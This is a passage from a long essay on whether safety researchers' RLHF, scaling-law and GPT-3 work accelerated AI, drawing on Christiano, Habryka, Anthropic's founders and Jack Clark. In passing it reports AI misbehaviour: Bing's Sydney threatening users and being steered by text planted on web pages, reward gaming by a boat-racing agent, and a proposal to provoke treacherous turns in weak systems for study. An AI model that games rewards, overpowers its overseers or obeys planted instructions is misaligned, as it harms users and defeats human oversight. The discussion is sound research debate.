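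Christiano's other concession was that the big argument that safety researchers made things worse comes from their involvement in training language models, not from RLHF. He found this the more interesting disagreement but did not say that he accepted the argument. He also limited it in his reply to a commenter who suggested that GPT had begun as a safety strategy. He said that Google researchers with ordinary interests in language had introduced the transformer, the type of network GPT uses, and that Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training it to predict text had no relationship to alignment.

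Christiano's own history makes it hard to separate RLHF from work on large models, because Irving's RLHF team also built infrastructure for them. If the stronger charge is that safety researchers helped to train language models, it also applies to the RLHF project.

Christiano wants researchers to deliberately produce treacherous turns in weak systems. Another commenter compared this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Christiano replied that a weak AI overpowering a weak overseer in a laboratory does not make a real takeover more likely. But he agreed that people tend to underestimate the risks of their own work, partly because they are attached to it and partly because the least worried people are the ones who do it. He thought this justified outside oversight.

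### Can RLHF have mattered if others would have done it anyway?

Christiano says that early RLHF work had significant value for safety and that others were certain to do it. Habryka suspected that this claim of certainty had become popular only after ChatGPT. He wrote that in arguments over the previous two years, people working on RLHF had told him that their work mattered because it might well not happen otherwise. He remembered Christiano doubting that RLHF would have much commercial effect, because if it did, people trying to sell AI would already be working on it. Habryka allowed that he might be misremembering.

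Christiano replied that he had always been sure someone would do RLHF sooner or later. His team did it "before it was a big deal commercially," he wrote, and others would have done it once it mattered. In his view, doing it early let researchers start on the next problem and steered people toward a cleaner and more flexible method, which is why he said that doing things sooner matters a lot.

The reply is consistent, and it also answers the charge that he counts an early start as a benefit for safety but ignores it as a cost, because safety researchers can gain more time than companies do. Suppose a safety team has a usable method at the start of 2019, while companies first need one for their products at the start of 2022 and could build it in six months. The safety researchers have then gained three and a half years, and the companies only six months.

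This supports Christiano only if companies could have caught up quickly, which Habryka doubted. He pointed out that when ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had its own RLHF system, and it shared many of the same people. The Conjecture staff argued similarly in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that few researchers work at the cutting edge, so an idea that seems obvious to one of them may not occur to the rest. They added that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration in this way, the total would soon be large.

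They also argued that a small early speedup grows into a large one because progress compounds. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that this does not follow from the exponential growth they assumed. If capabilities double every twelve months, a sudden 10 percent gain puts the field about 1.7 months ahead (12 × log₂(1.1)). Ten years later, the field is still only 1.7 months ahead, although the gap in capabilities has grown.

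Christiano's argument also requires safety researchers to have used their extra years well, and his own concession weakens this part of it. If debate and amplification needed models a hundred times larger than he expected, much of the head start passed before researchers could begin the work it was meant to enable. They still gained experience with human feedback and learned that it was practical, but that benefit is smaller than the one he had planned for in 2017.

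### What he has said since

In October 2023, Christiano discussed the question again on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, said that RLHF had helped create ChatGPT and so had drawn billions of dollars into AI. Christiano said that slower AI development would be quite good on balance. He guessed that the attention ChatGPT attracted had been net negative, though he did not find this clear, and he was glad that governments had started to discuss AI. He said he had pretty much expected RLHF to happen at some point, so his contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration," meaning that he had made RLHF arrive sooner.

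He was also more direct than in January about the link between alignment and capabilities. He told Patel that "some degree of alignment makes AI systems much more usable," and that anyone who extends it contributes to all the other harms that AI can do. An authoritarian government now needs the cooperation of many people, and obedient AI systems could replace them. He said that someone who thinks AI is bad on balance, even without the risk of a takeover, could reasonably conclude that alignment research does net harm. He rejects that conclusion because he cares so much about takeover, and he expects alignment work to reduce that risk significantly before it speeds AI up by as much as a year. If people want to hold AI back, he would rather they limit computing power or the building of powerful models than give up on making AI do what its users want.

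Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, starts from the harms that Christiano sets aside. He argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligent AI is the power it gives people, including the power to create dangerous technologies more easily, whether or not the AI ever escapes control. This danger would remain even if a perfectly obedient AI removed the one Christiano worries about most. Nielsen concludes that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities.

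## Did RLHF make ChatGPT possible?

Habryka and Christiano disagree about why ChatGPT succeeded. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka wrote that "approximately the only difference from GPT-3 was the presence of RLHF." Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk with ordinary users, while its earlier models were mainly for software developers, and had made it very easy to try. He also cited how much language models had improved since 2020 without people noticing. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had only trained the model to imitate good dialogues.

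### What else had changed since GPT-3

Habryka's claim is too strong as he put it, because OpenAI had also replaced the underlying model. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that ChatGPT was built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. Christiano pointed to significant gains in capability between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The data for fine-tuning had changed as well. Contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies from the chatbot. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said the conversational data "had a big positive impact" (Heaven 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). His remark doesn't favour either side, since OpenAI used the conversations for supervised fine-tuning and the rankings for RLHF.

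Jan Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year before ChatGPT. But for most of that year, developers were not using a model trained with RLHF, although many thought they were. The earlier availability of those models therefore doesn't show that only the chat window and the price were new.

### The two davinci models

The model in question was text-davinci-002. OpenAI released its successor, text-davinci-003, on 28 November 2022, days before ChatGPT. According to the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI made 002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7. It trained 003 with RLHF, using a reward model. The two models therefore offer a natural comparison between the methods.

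Until October 2022, OpenAI did not disclose how it had trained 002. *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, a LessWrong post from February 2025, accuses the company of misleading readers for ten months. One person replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied but had done little to clear up the confusion. Either way, people who judged RLHF in mid-2022 by trying 002 were using a model trained without it.

Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares the two models. Scale had supplied the human feedback for 003, so it had an interest in the result. Its staff asked both models to label 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. When the prompt included four worked examples, 002 got 91.6 percent right and 003 got 87.2 percent. Without examples, 003's accuracy was more than 30 percent higher than 002's, and about the same as 002's with examples. The newer model could also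 write rhyming poems, which 002 mostly failed to do. Its summaries were about 65 percent longer, but the extra length didn't always make them better.

Christiano called the difference between the two models real but modest. That seems fair for what skilled users could do with them. But few ordinary users will write four worked examples before asking a question, so doing well without them matters much more in a chatbot than in a developer's toolkit. One commenter who had used 002 to generate dialogues found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. Another thought ChatGPT was roughly equal to 003 and more annoying.

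However, the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of RLHF. The two models seem to have had similar foundations, since OpenAI's list of models puts both in the GPT-3.5 series (reproduced on a Microsoft help forum by YutongTie-MSFT, 2023, in *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*). But commenters on Christiano's post pointed out that 003 might have had different data or other improvements unrelated to RLHF.

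A second problem is that people's ratings went into both models. OpenAI used them to choose the outputs that 002 would imitate and to train 003's reward model. In rejection sampling, a method between these two, a reward model scores the outputs and the language model trains on the best ones. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* presents it as a natural step before full RLHF. Some researchers count 002's training as a kind of reinforcement learning. A small gap between 002 and 003 would therefore suggest that OpenAI could have skipped the reinforcement-learning algorithm, but it would not show that OpenAI could have managed without people rating the model's outputs.

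### The InstructGPT experiment

The InstructGPT experiment of 2022 is a better test of the method, because Ouyang and colleagues started every version from GPT-3. They tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Raters preferred the RLHF model to one trained with supervised fine-tuning alone about 73 percent of the time. A separate group of raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

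The team also used supervised fine-tuning to train models on two large public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, with about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. Both models did slightly worse than the supervised model trained on the contractors' roughly 13,000 prompts. The public collections were largely tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

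Christiano wrote in January 2023 that imitation works "nearly as well" as RLHF. A 73 percent preference for the RLHF model is hard to reconcile with that, though the experiment may exaggerate the advantage of reinforcement learning. The RLHF model had learned from everything the supervised model had, plus human rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues did not test how well a supervised model would have done if the contractors had spent the ranking time writing or correcting more examples. Only about 8 percent of the prompts in the ranking data were chat, so the result may not fully apply to a conversational product.

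Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. If so little extra compute could improve a model more than making it a hundred times larger, RLHF was commercially important, as Habryka said. A rival with a good base model would also have had enough compute to copy it.

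### Could good examples have been enough?

The best-known evidence for Christiano's side is *LIMA* (May 2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on only 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from internet forums and similar sites and wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65 percent of comparisons, Google Bard's in 58 percent and GPT-4's in 43 percent.

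Zhou and colleagues also tested conversation, which is more relevant to ChatGPT. With no dialogues in its training data, LIMA failed in 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 dialogues, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent. They argue that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style to use.

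LIMA shows that a strong model needs few examples to become a decent chatbot. It doesn't show that RLHF adds little, because LIMA and text-davinci-003 were built on different base models, and Zhou and colleagues didn't train an RLHF version of LIMA. They also worked after ChatGPT's release, so they already knew what a popular assistant looked like. They found LIMA less robust than commercial products, because an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a weak answer. It answered 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and began explaining how to give it.

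John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, gave an answer between Christiano's and Habryka's. In May 2024 Patel asked him whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close," though it would not have been trivial. He said a single round of training on text written by people probably would not have been enough. It would have taken several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs, which he said "looks a bit more like RL."

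He explained that even excellent human writing can be hard for a model to imitate, because the writer may do things the model can't. OpenAI had described a related problem in the launch post, that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the example's writer knows. Suppose a contractor correctly names the architect of an obscure church. Learning that fact won't help a model that has never come across the church answer questions about other churches, but the model can learn to answer questions about architects with a confident name. If people judge the model's own answers instead, they can mark down made-up names, provided they check.

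Schulman's account is the best evidence because he built the system and had tried the alternatives, although he was speaking from memory eighteen months later. It supports Christiano's view that OpenAI could have made a similar chatbot without RLHF. It also suggests that the substitute would have taken more work than writing good dialogues, and would have used RLHF's central idea of improving a model through people's reactions to its output.

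Schulman added that OpenAI had released another model trained with reinforcement learning shortly before ChatGPT, and that putting that model in a chat window would also have come decently close to ChatGPT. He described it as good at poetry but less reliable about facts and about its own limits, which fits text-davinci-003. ChatGPT followed within days, so nobody can tell how the public would have received a chatbot built on that model.

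Christiano thought Schulman's team would have used RLHF even without his own earlier work, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after seeing GPT-3. Schulman gave Patel the same account of his move to language models. Habryka was not persuaded, because he considered Schulman another safety-motivated researcher, who might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said that an RLHF team at a laboratory with no connections to AI safety would be better evidence for Christiano's view.

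### Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Habryka saw this as a test of his argument. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft used supervised training on chat transcripts instead of OpenAI's RLHF. If that was right, Habryka wrote, RLHF determined whether a company could sell the product. He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix Sydney with RLHF.

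One commenter objected that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, and that good supervised fine-tuning could have produced a much better chatbot. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, though neither had used RLHF. Habryka found this plausible but was somewhat sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft relied on more supervised training alone, the chatbot would still fail in much worse ways than ChatGPT did.

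The story about Sydney's training was a guess, and OpenAI's public statements do not confirm it. The company told Heaven that Bing ran on a next-generation model that Microsoft had customised for search and that incorporated advances from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5. Those advances could include RLHF, in which case Sydney would not show how a chatbot behaves without it. Bing's chatbot could also read web pages, and some users deliberately planted text online to steer it. ChatGPT did not have that weakness at launch. Comparing the two chatbots can't isolate the effect of one training method, because they also differed in base model, company and access to the internet.

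Gwern, however, pointed out that a small difference in accuracy on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave with hostile users. Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent terrible ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product based largely on how well it avoids terrible answers.

The evidence for this guess is mixed. LIMA's unsafe answers fit it. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI also told Heaven that ChatGPT had learned to refuse many requests just from training on human preferences. But in tests by Ouyang and colleagues, the supervised model was the least toxic, possibly because its answers were very short or poor. InstructGPT produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to, since the team had told raters to put helpfulness first during training. RLHF makes a model better at whatever its raters reward,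 and in 2022 they were not yet mainly rewarding refusals.

### From human ratings to checkable answers

Fine-tuning became more important after ChatGPT. In 2024, Patel said that the latest GPT-4 scored about 100 points higher in a public ranking than the original release, and Schulman attributed most of the gain to work done after the initial training. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 100-point lead means that people prefer the newer version about 64 percent of the time. Schulman credited more and better data and repeated rounds of release and feedback, so the figure does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

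Since then, reinforcement learning has taken on a larger role. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes InstructGPT's three steps as the standard recipe of 2022 and 2023. In 2024, developers of open models such as Tülu 3 replaced the middle of the recipe with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. They then added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. Large-scale reinforcement learning became central in 2025 with R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By 2026, developers were training many specialist models and using several of them as teachers for another model.

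A checkable task might be a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to supply a good solution, but reinforcement learning on these tasks needs only a way to recognise one, so the model can find solutions that no contractor could have written. The gain from reinforcement learning can therefore be much larger than it was for ChatGPT, where skilled people could write good replies themselves, so R1's success is weak evidence about whether OpenAI needed RLHF in 2022.

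Training on checkable tasks descends only partly from RLHF. As in the work of Ziegler's team and Ouyang's, a pretrained language model writes a whole answer, receives a score and is adjusted to score higher. Laboratories that had done RLHF already had the software and experience for this. But the new method replaces the distinctive part of RLHF, a reward model that learns from people's judgments, with a program that marks answers right or wrong. Such a program is closer to the hand-written rewards that researchers had long used to train programs to play games, and that Christiano and colleagues were trying to do without in 2017. Anyone who holds RLHF responsible for today's reasoning models would have to argue that laboratories would otherwise have been slow to try this older kind of reinforcement learning on language models.

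## What do the authors of scaling laws and GPT-3 say?

Christiano thought the big argument against safety researchers concerned their work on language models, not RLHF. Most of the people best placed to answer it left OpenAI together and founded Anthropic. Their remarks appear in interviews, a company essay, a filmed conversation and two pieces by Jack Clark. None of these sources gives an estimate like Christiano's that his work brought powerful AI a few days closer. The founders take credit for the research and explain why they thought it would help safety, but only Clark says much about what it led to.

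### Taking credit

On his website, Amodei says that he "led the development of large language models like GPT-2 and GPT-3" at OpenAI, and he calls himself the co-inventor of RLHF. The contribution statement in the GPT-3 paper supports his claim to have led GPT-3. GPT-2 was more of a joint effort. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao writes that Alec Radford collected a bigger dataset while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models.

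Amodei told the venture capital firm a16z that GPT-2 gave him his confidence in scaling. The model could translate an English sentence into French after a user showed it five example translations. In his second interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he traced the idea further back, to a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis," which was not specifically about language models. He dated the hypothesis to 2017 but recalled that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document. OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, so he may be off by a year.

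According to Anthropic's *Core views* essay of March 2023, some of the company's future founders noticed in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently smarter. In 2019, several of them made this idea precise with scaling laws. "Justified in part by these results," the team then led the effort to train GPT-3. Daniela Amodei had told the Future of Life Institute in March 2022 that her team was known for GPT-3 and scaling laws.

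If the scaling laws helped to justify the cost of GPT-3, their authors described a trend and also gave OpenAI a reason to pay for continuing it.

Anthropic also wrote in the essay that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It counts work that makes language models more efficient as capabilities research. The advice that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 on how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data fits that description well. By the standard the founders had adopted by 2023, that advice probably should not have been published, though Anthropic doesn't draw this conclusion.

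### Why safety researchers wanted larger models

A person can teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing between short clips, but cannot teach it much about honesty or fairness that way. For that, the AI has to understand the person's language well enough for their feedback to be meaningful. Christiano's 2017 prototype was not good enough, so the researchers wanted better language models.

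Amodei gave this explanation at the time, telling Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences," one that people could interact with and give feedback to. Hao told Democracy Now! that she spent three days inside OpenAI that year as the first journalist to profile it.

The founders told the story again in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation that Anthropic filmed some time after 2023. The transcript does not label the speakers. One recalls that people used to imagine a very powerful AI that did not understand human values, or could not even communicate with us, but that language models seemed to guarantee an AI would pick up people's unstated knowledge. Another adds that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up," because the existing models weren't smart enough for it.

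Anthropic had made a weaker claim in a footnote to *Core views*. It said that scaling laws justified the expense, and that "another underlying motivation" was to move toward AIs that could read and write, so that researchers could more easily train AIs to engage with human values.

The footnote is easier to believe than "the whole reason." Amodei's remark to Hao shows that the motive existed well before ChatGPT made it useful as a defence. The overlap between Irving's RLHF team and the work on large models is also evidence for the motive. But Kaplan and colleagues gave scientific reasons for the scaling laws, and the need for models that could learn from feedback doesn't explain why GPT-3 had to be so large. The small InstructGPT model that raters later preferred to GPT-3 had slightly fewer parameters than GPT-2. Nobody knew of this result in 2019, but it means that RLHF could do a lot without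 a model of GPT-3's size.

Hao reports a different argument for GPT-3's size. She writes that Amodei told colleagues OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, and that a bigger jump would give it a longer lead. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 specialised chips, and Amodei wanted to use them all at once, at a time when researchers still considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some of his colleagues argued that scaling more gradually would be more measured and predictable. If Hao is right, these colleagues offered Amodei a way to get better models for safety research with less acceleration, and he turned it down.

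Amodei made a stronger case for very large models on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, where he compared scaling and safety to two snakes coiled around each other. He said that in 2018 he and his colleagues had expected human feedback to fall short and debate and amplification to replace it. But when researchers tried debate, the models were too weak. Two models have to argue coherently enough for a person to judge the winner, and he thought this required models at the frontier or even beyond it. He added that inventing a method is a very small part of the work, because people find ten new ways it can go wrong when they try it.

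Christiano had learned the same thing about debate, but he conceded that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to build the tools they needed. Amodei's argument shows that somebody had to build large models before anyone could test these methods, but not that safety researchers had to do it, or had to do it in 2020. That depends on how soon others would have built them.

### Scaling laws as a warning

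The founders give a second reason for the scaling work. One speaker in *Building Anthropic* says that Amodei's safety team did it because forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. Another, who came from physics, says they met resistance from AI researchers, who had lived through long periods of disappointment and thought it was not respectable to expect too much. A researcher who doesn't believe that AI can become very powerful has little reason to worry about it, and the founders hoped that a reliable forecast would change minds.

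Anthropic later used the scaling laws in this way. In *Core views*, it attributed most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to about 250 times more computing power, and expected the largest models to use roughly 1,000 times more within five years. With the exponent Kaplan and colleagues measured, the first increase cuts prediction error by about 24 percent and the second by about 29 percent. Anthropic concluded that the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade was more than 10 percent. The scaling laws predict only the fall in error, and Anthropic acknowledged that it needed "informed intuition" to get from there to human-level performance.

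Researchers can't use a forecast to warn people about powerful AI without also showing them how to build it, which weakens this reason. Anyone persuaded by the scaling laws that larger models will be dangerous has also learned that they will be capable, and an investor may care more about their capabilities than the danger.

Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team before joining Anthropic, hoped for a kind of scaling law that would avoid this problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), he suggested that a model's alignment might also change predictably with its size and the amount of training signal it gets. Researchers could then measure safety in small models and estimate it for models nobody had built. Olah thought this would be a remarkable change because safety work is "always playing catch-up." He called it a reason for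 excitement "separate from the capabilities implications," which he did not discuss.

The Amodeis gave further reasons in their Future of Life Institute interview. Daniela Amodei said that models of different sizes have different safety problems. A small model that can't answer a question may contradict itself when a user keeps asking, while a larger one may repeatedly defend a false answer. Dario Amodei pointed out that abilities can appear suddenly while prediction error falls smoothly. A model with 5 billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, but one with 100 billion got 70 or 80 percent of such sums right. He thought studying such jumps might prepare researchers for more dangerous ones.

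He also compared large models to an office or a computing cluster, which are neutral until people decide what to do with them. His later remarks make this comparison hard to accept. In August 2023 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that fine-tuning only teaches a model not to show its worrying knowledge and abilities, and doesn't remove them. If so, a laboratory that trains a larger model has already created the dangerous knowledge and abilities, whatever it later does with the model.

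### Was RLHF safety research?

Anthropic has also defended the other line of work. In *Core views*, Anthropic took up a frequent dispute among safety researchers, over whether RLHF counts as safety work even though companies profit from it. Anthropic's answer was yes, for three reasons:

- Later safety methods depended on it. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles and trains on those judgments.
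- It makes AI systems more honest and easier to correct, so they can help with alignment research.
- If alignment research also makes models more valuable, companies have a reason to invest more in it.

The last reason depends on the effect critics object to, because RLHF can interest companies in safety only to the extent that it improves their products, and better products also attract money to AI. The first reason shows that RLHF was useful to later researchers, but its value for safety then depends on whether the later methods will work on very powerful systems. Anthropic wrote in the same essay that nobody yet knew how to make such systems reliably safe.

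In the essay, Anthropic does admit to speeding up AI, but only conditionally. It considers three possibilities: safety is fairly easy, hard but achievable, or essentially impossible. In the easy case, RLHF and Constitutional AI may already be largely sufficient, and the company's alignment work will "likely speed the pace" at which advanced AI becomes useful, which Anthropic counts as a benefit. In the impossible case, the same speed would bring a catastrophe closer, and safety researchers could at most provide evidence for stopping. Someone who thinks the impossible case is likely can therefore agree with Anthropic about what RLHF does and still consider it a mistake.

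### Clark on withholding GPT-2

Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release, described his essay *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) as "part of me reckoning with my own role in all of this." In it, he mostly reckons with OpenAI's predictions about misuse and its decision to hold back the full model because of them.

In 2019, OpenAI listed writing assistants and better dialogue systems among the benefits of language models, and fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam among the dangers. Clark says all of this happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out much later, and that the harms had been less significant than he expected. OpenAI missed what he considers probably the most disruptive use so far, people producing low-grade text to make money online. He had pictured misuse by an "evil OpenAI" with similar skill and resources, but in practice misuse spread once the tools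 became very easy to use. He also regrets that the team tested fake news written by GPT-2 but did no experiment on impersonation before warning about it.

Clark believes that OpenAI provoked other groups into building and releasing similar models when it broke the norm of open release and withheld GPT-2. He names CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and GROVER, and suspects that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had released it. If he is right, the precaution sped up the spread of the technology. But he offers no evidence of what those teams would otherwise have done, and copies of GPT-2 don't necessarily bring a more capable model closer.

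Clark also doubts that holding back the technology could have worked for long, writing that "you cannot control a technology" that gets so much cheaper so quickly. He started from a public estimate that GPT-2 cost $50,000 to train, and calculated that training the same model in 2024 cost about $250. He doubled both figures to be cautious. Either way, the cost fell 200-fold in five years, or by nearly two-thirds every year. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, a note on Clark's essay, put the 2024 cost even lower, at around $20.

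This is a good argument against expecting any model to stay out of reach forever, but a weaker one against delay, because the price took five years to fall that far. Clark calls GPT-2 "a case of time travel" because, he says, OpenAI spent what was then an irrational amount on something that would later be trivially cheap. Spending more to have something sooner can fairly be called acceleration. Near the end he goes further, saying that "because of things like GPT-2" the AI sector was undergoing large-scale industrialisation. He does not say how much later this would have happened without GPT-2, or whether he wishes it had happened later.

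Clark concludes that a person who imagines a risk correctly may still be wrong about its timing and severity, and that a government that acts on the forecast may be unable to undo the results. He calls policy "a ratchet" because governments rarely give back power. He had come to disagree with proposals to license AI developers, make large open models harder to release, pause AI worldwide or create new agencies that every release must satisfy. He now preferred a few measures that would be good in any future. He still felt sure of only one, OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI's abilities and effects.

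But he recognised that his doubts might be mistaken too. He wrote that significant regulation might be necessary if AI continued to improve as he and his colleagues expected. He wondered whether people making confident claims about GPT-4 and Claude 3, himself included, were repeating the mistakes of 2019.

### Clark's fear in 2025

Sixteen months later, Clark was much more certain about the technology. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech at a conference in Berkeley, Clark (2025) said that after ten years of watching new abilities emerge from greater computing power, he had to "admit defeat" as a sceptic, and he saw no technical obstacles ahead. He said he was optimistic about both the pace of AI and the chances of aligning it, but also "deeply afraid."

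Clark remembered walking around OpenAI's office with Dario Amodei in the days of GPT-1 and GPT-2, feeling that they were "seeing around a corner others didn't know was there." The path to powerful AI seemed clear, "and we were a little frightened." In December 2016, they had written about an example of what could go wrong, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the boat went round in circles, repeatedly catching fire, because it could collect more points that way. Amodei said he loved the boat because it explained the safety problem. Clark told the Berkeley audience that a language model trained to seem helpful has the same problem.

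His memory of the office shows that he was already afraid before ChatGPT. It also makes the early publications harder to dismiss as harmless. If others really hadn't seen what he and Amodei saw, they learned it from GPT-2 and the scaling laws sooner than they would have on their own.

In 2025 Clark still favoured disclosure. He urged the public to force AI companies to share data on employment, monitor harm to mental health and publish details of misaligned behaviour. He no longer dwelt on the danger of giving governments power, and he noted that a public crisis might allow far more ambitious policies. He said he felt "a lot of responsibility" for his own role and his company's, but did not say what he would have done differently.

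### Credit, acceleration and justification

| Statement | Claims credit | Admits acceleration | Justifies the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei to Hao, 2019 | No | No | Yes: feedback about values |
| Olah to 80,000 Hours, 2021 | No | Mentions capabilities only in passing | Yes: predicting safety |
| Dario and Daniela Amodei to the Future of Life Institute, 2022 | Yes | No | Yes: studying problems that appear with size |
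| Anthropic, *Core views*, 2023 | Yes | Conditionally, for alignment work | Yes: values, and RLHF as safety research |
| Dario Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast, 2023 | No | No | Yes: debate needs strong models |
| Amodei, website biography | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, *Building Anthropic* | Yes | No | Yes: RLHF and forecasting |
| Clark, 2024 | Yes | Yes, without an estimate | No |
| Clark, 2025 | Yes | Accepts responsibility for a role | No |

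Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Benjamin Mann, the second author of the GPT-3 paper, have no rows of their own in the table. In *Building Anthropic*, a colleague asks Kaplan why he works on AI, and he answers that he had got bored with physics and wanted to spend time with more of his friends. This sounds half joking and adds nothing to the thin evidence that he had a safety motive for the scaling laws. Another speaker, apparently Brown, says that he wanted to help with AI safety but wasn't good enough at mathematics, and that he joined OpenAI when people there told him he could contribute as an engineer. Neither remark is about whether the work sped up AI. Any of the four may have discussed that elsewhere, so their absence from the table is not evidence that they have avoided the subject.

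## Would others have scaled language models anyway?

The most common defence of the scaling work is that somebody would have trained a giant language model whether or not safety researchers took part, since Google had invented the transformer and several companies had more computers than OpenAI. Christiano leans toward this kind of explanation. In the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he said he tends to think that "fundamentals matter more," while Habryka sees events as "more contingent and random."

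Someone can call a development inevitable without knowing when it would have happened. GPT-3 would count as inevitable whether the next team needed four months or four years to build it. The likely delay also differs for the scaling laws, GPT-3 and RLHF.

### Earlier scaling laws

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published scaling laws in December 2017, two years before OpenAI did. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models for translation, text prediction, image recognition and speech on increasingly large shares of a dataset. The training took about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields, error fell as a power law of the amount of data. For models that predicted the next word, the exponent was about 0.066, so using ten times as much data cut the loss by about 14 percent. The team pointed out that companies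 could use such curves to estimate the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy.

Baidu's study came before OpenAI's first GPT model, but it was linked to the people who later did the scaling work. Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu. Hestness and colleagues used his team's speech model and data, and cited the team's 2016 finding that errors fell as a power law when the data grew.

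A group led from MIT went further in September 2019. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and model size into one formula. In its simplest form, it is

error = a × n^(−α) + b × m^(−β) + c

where n is the amount of training data, m is the number of parameters, and c is the error that remains however large both become. The team found the other constants by fitting the formula to small models. It could then predict the error of models with 16 times as many parameters and 8 times as much data, typically to within 5 percent. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that this formula resembled theirs. They had finished their own work before one of Rosenfeld's papers appeared, so the two groups seem to have made the discovery independently.

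OpenAI added a scaling law for computing power, tests on much larger models and advice on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. Its largest language model had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 41 million for Rosenfeld's. The advice mattered because it favoured larger models. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had found that the best model size grows about fivefold when the dataset grows tenfold, whereas Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended a fivefold larger model for only twice the data. A company that relied on Baidu's results would have had less reason to build a model as large as GPT-3.

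### How close was Google?

Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. Google's researchers ran several large language projects at around the same time. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), a study of the projects' energy use, gives their dates and computing power.

| Model | When it ran | Parameters | Chips | Computing power compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
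| T5 | September 2019 | 11 billion | 512 | 13% |
| Meena | December 2019 | 2.6 billion | 1,024 | 36% |
| GShard | April 2020 | 619 billion | 1,024 | 4% |
| Switch Transformer | October 2020 | 1.5 trillion | 1,024 | 26% |

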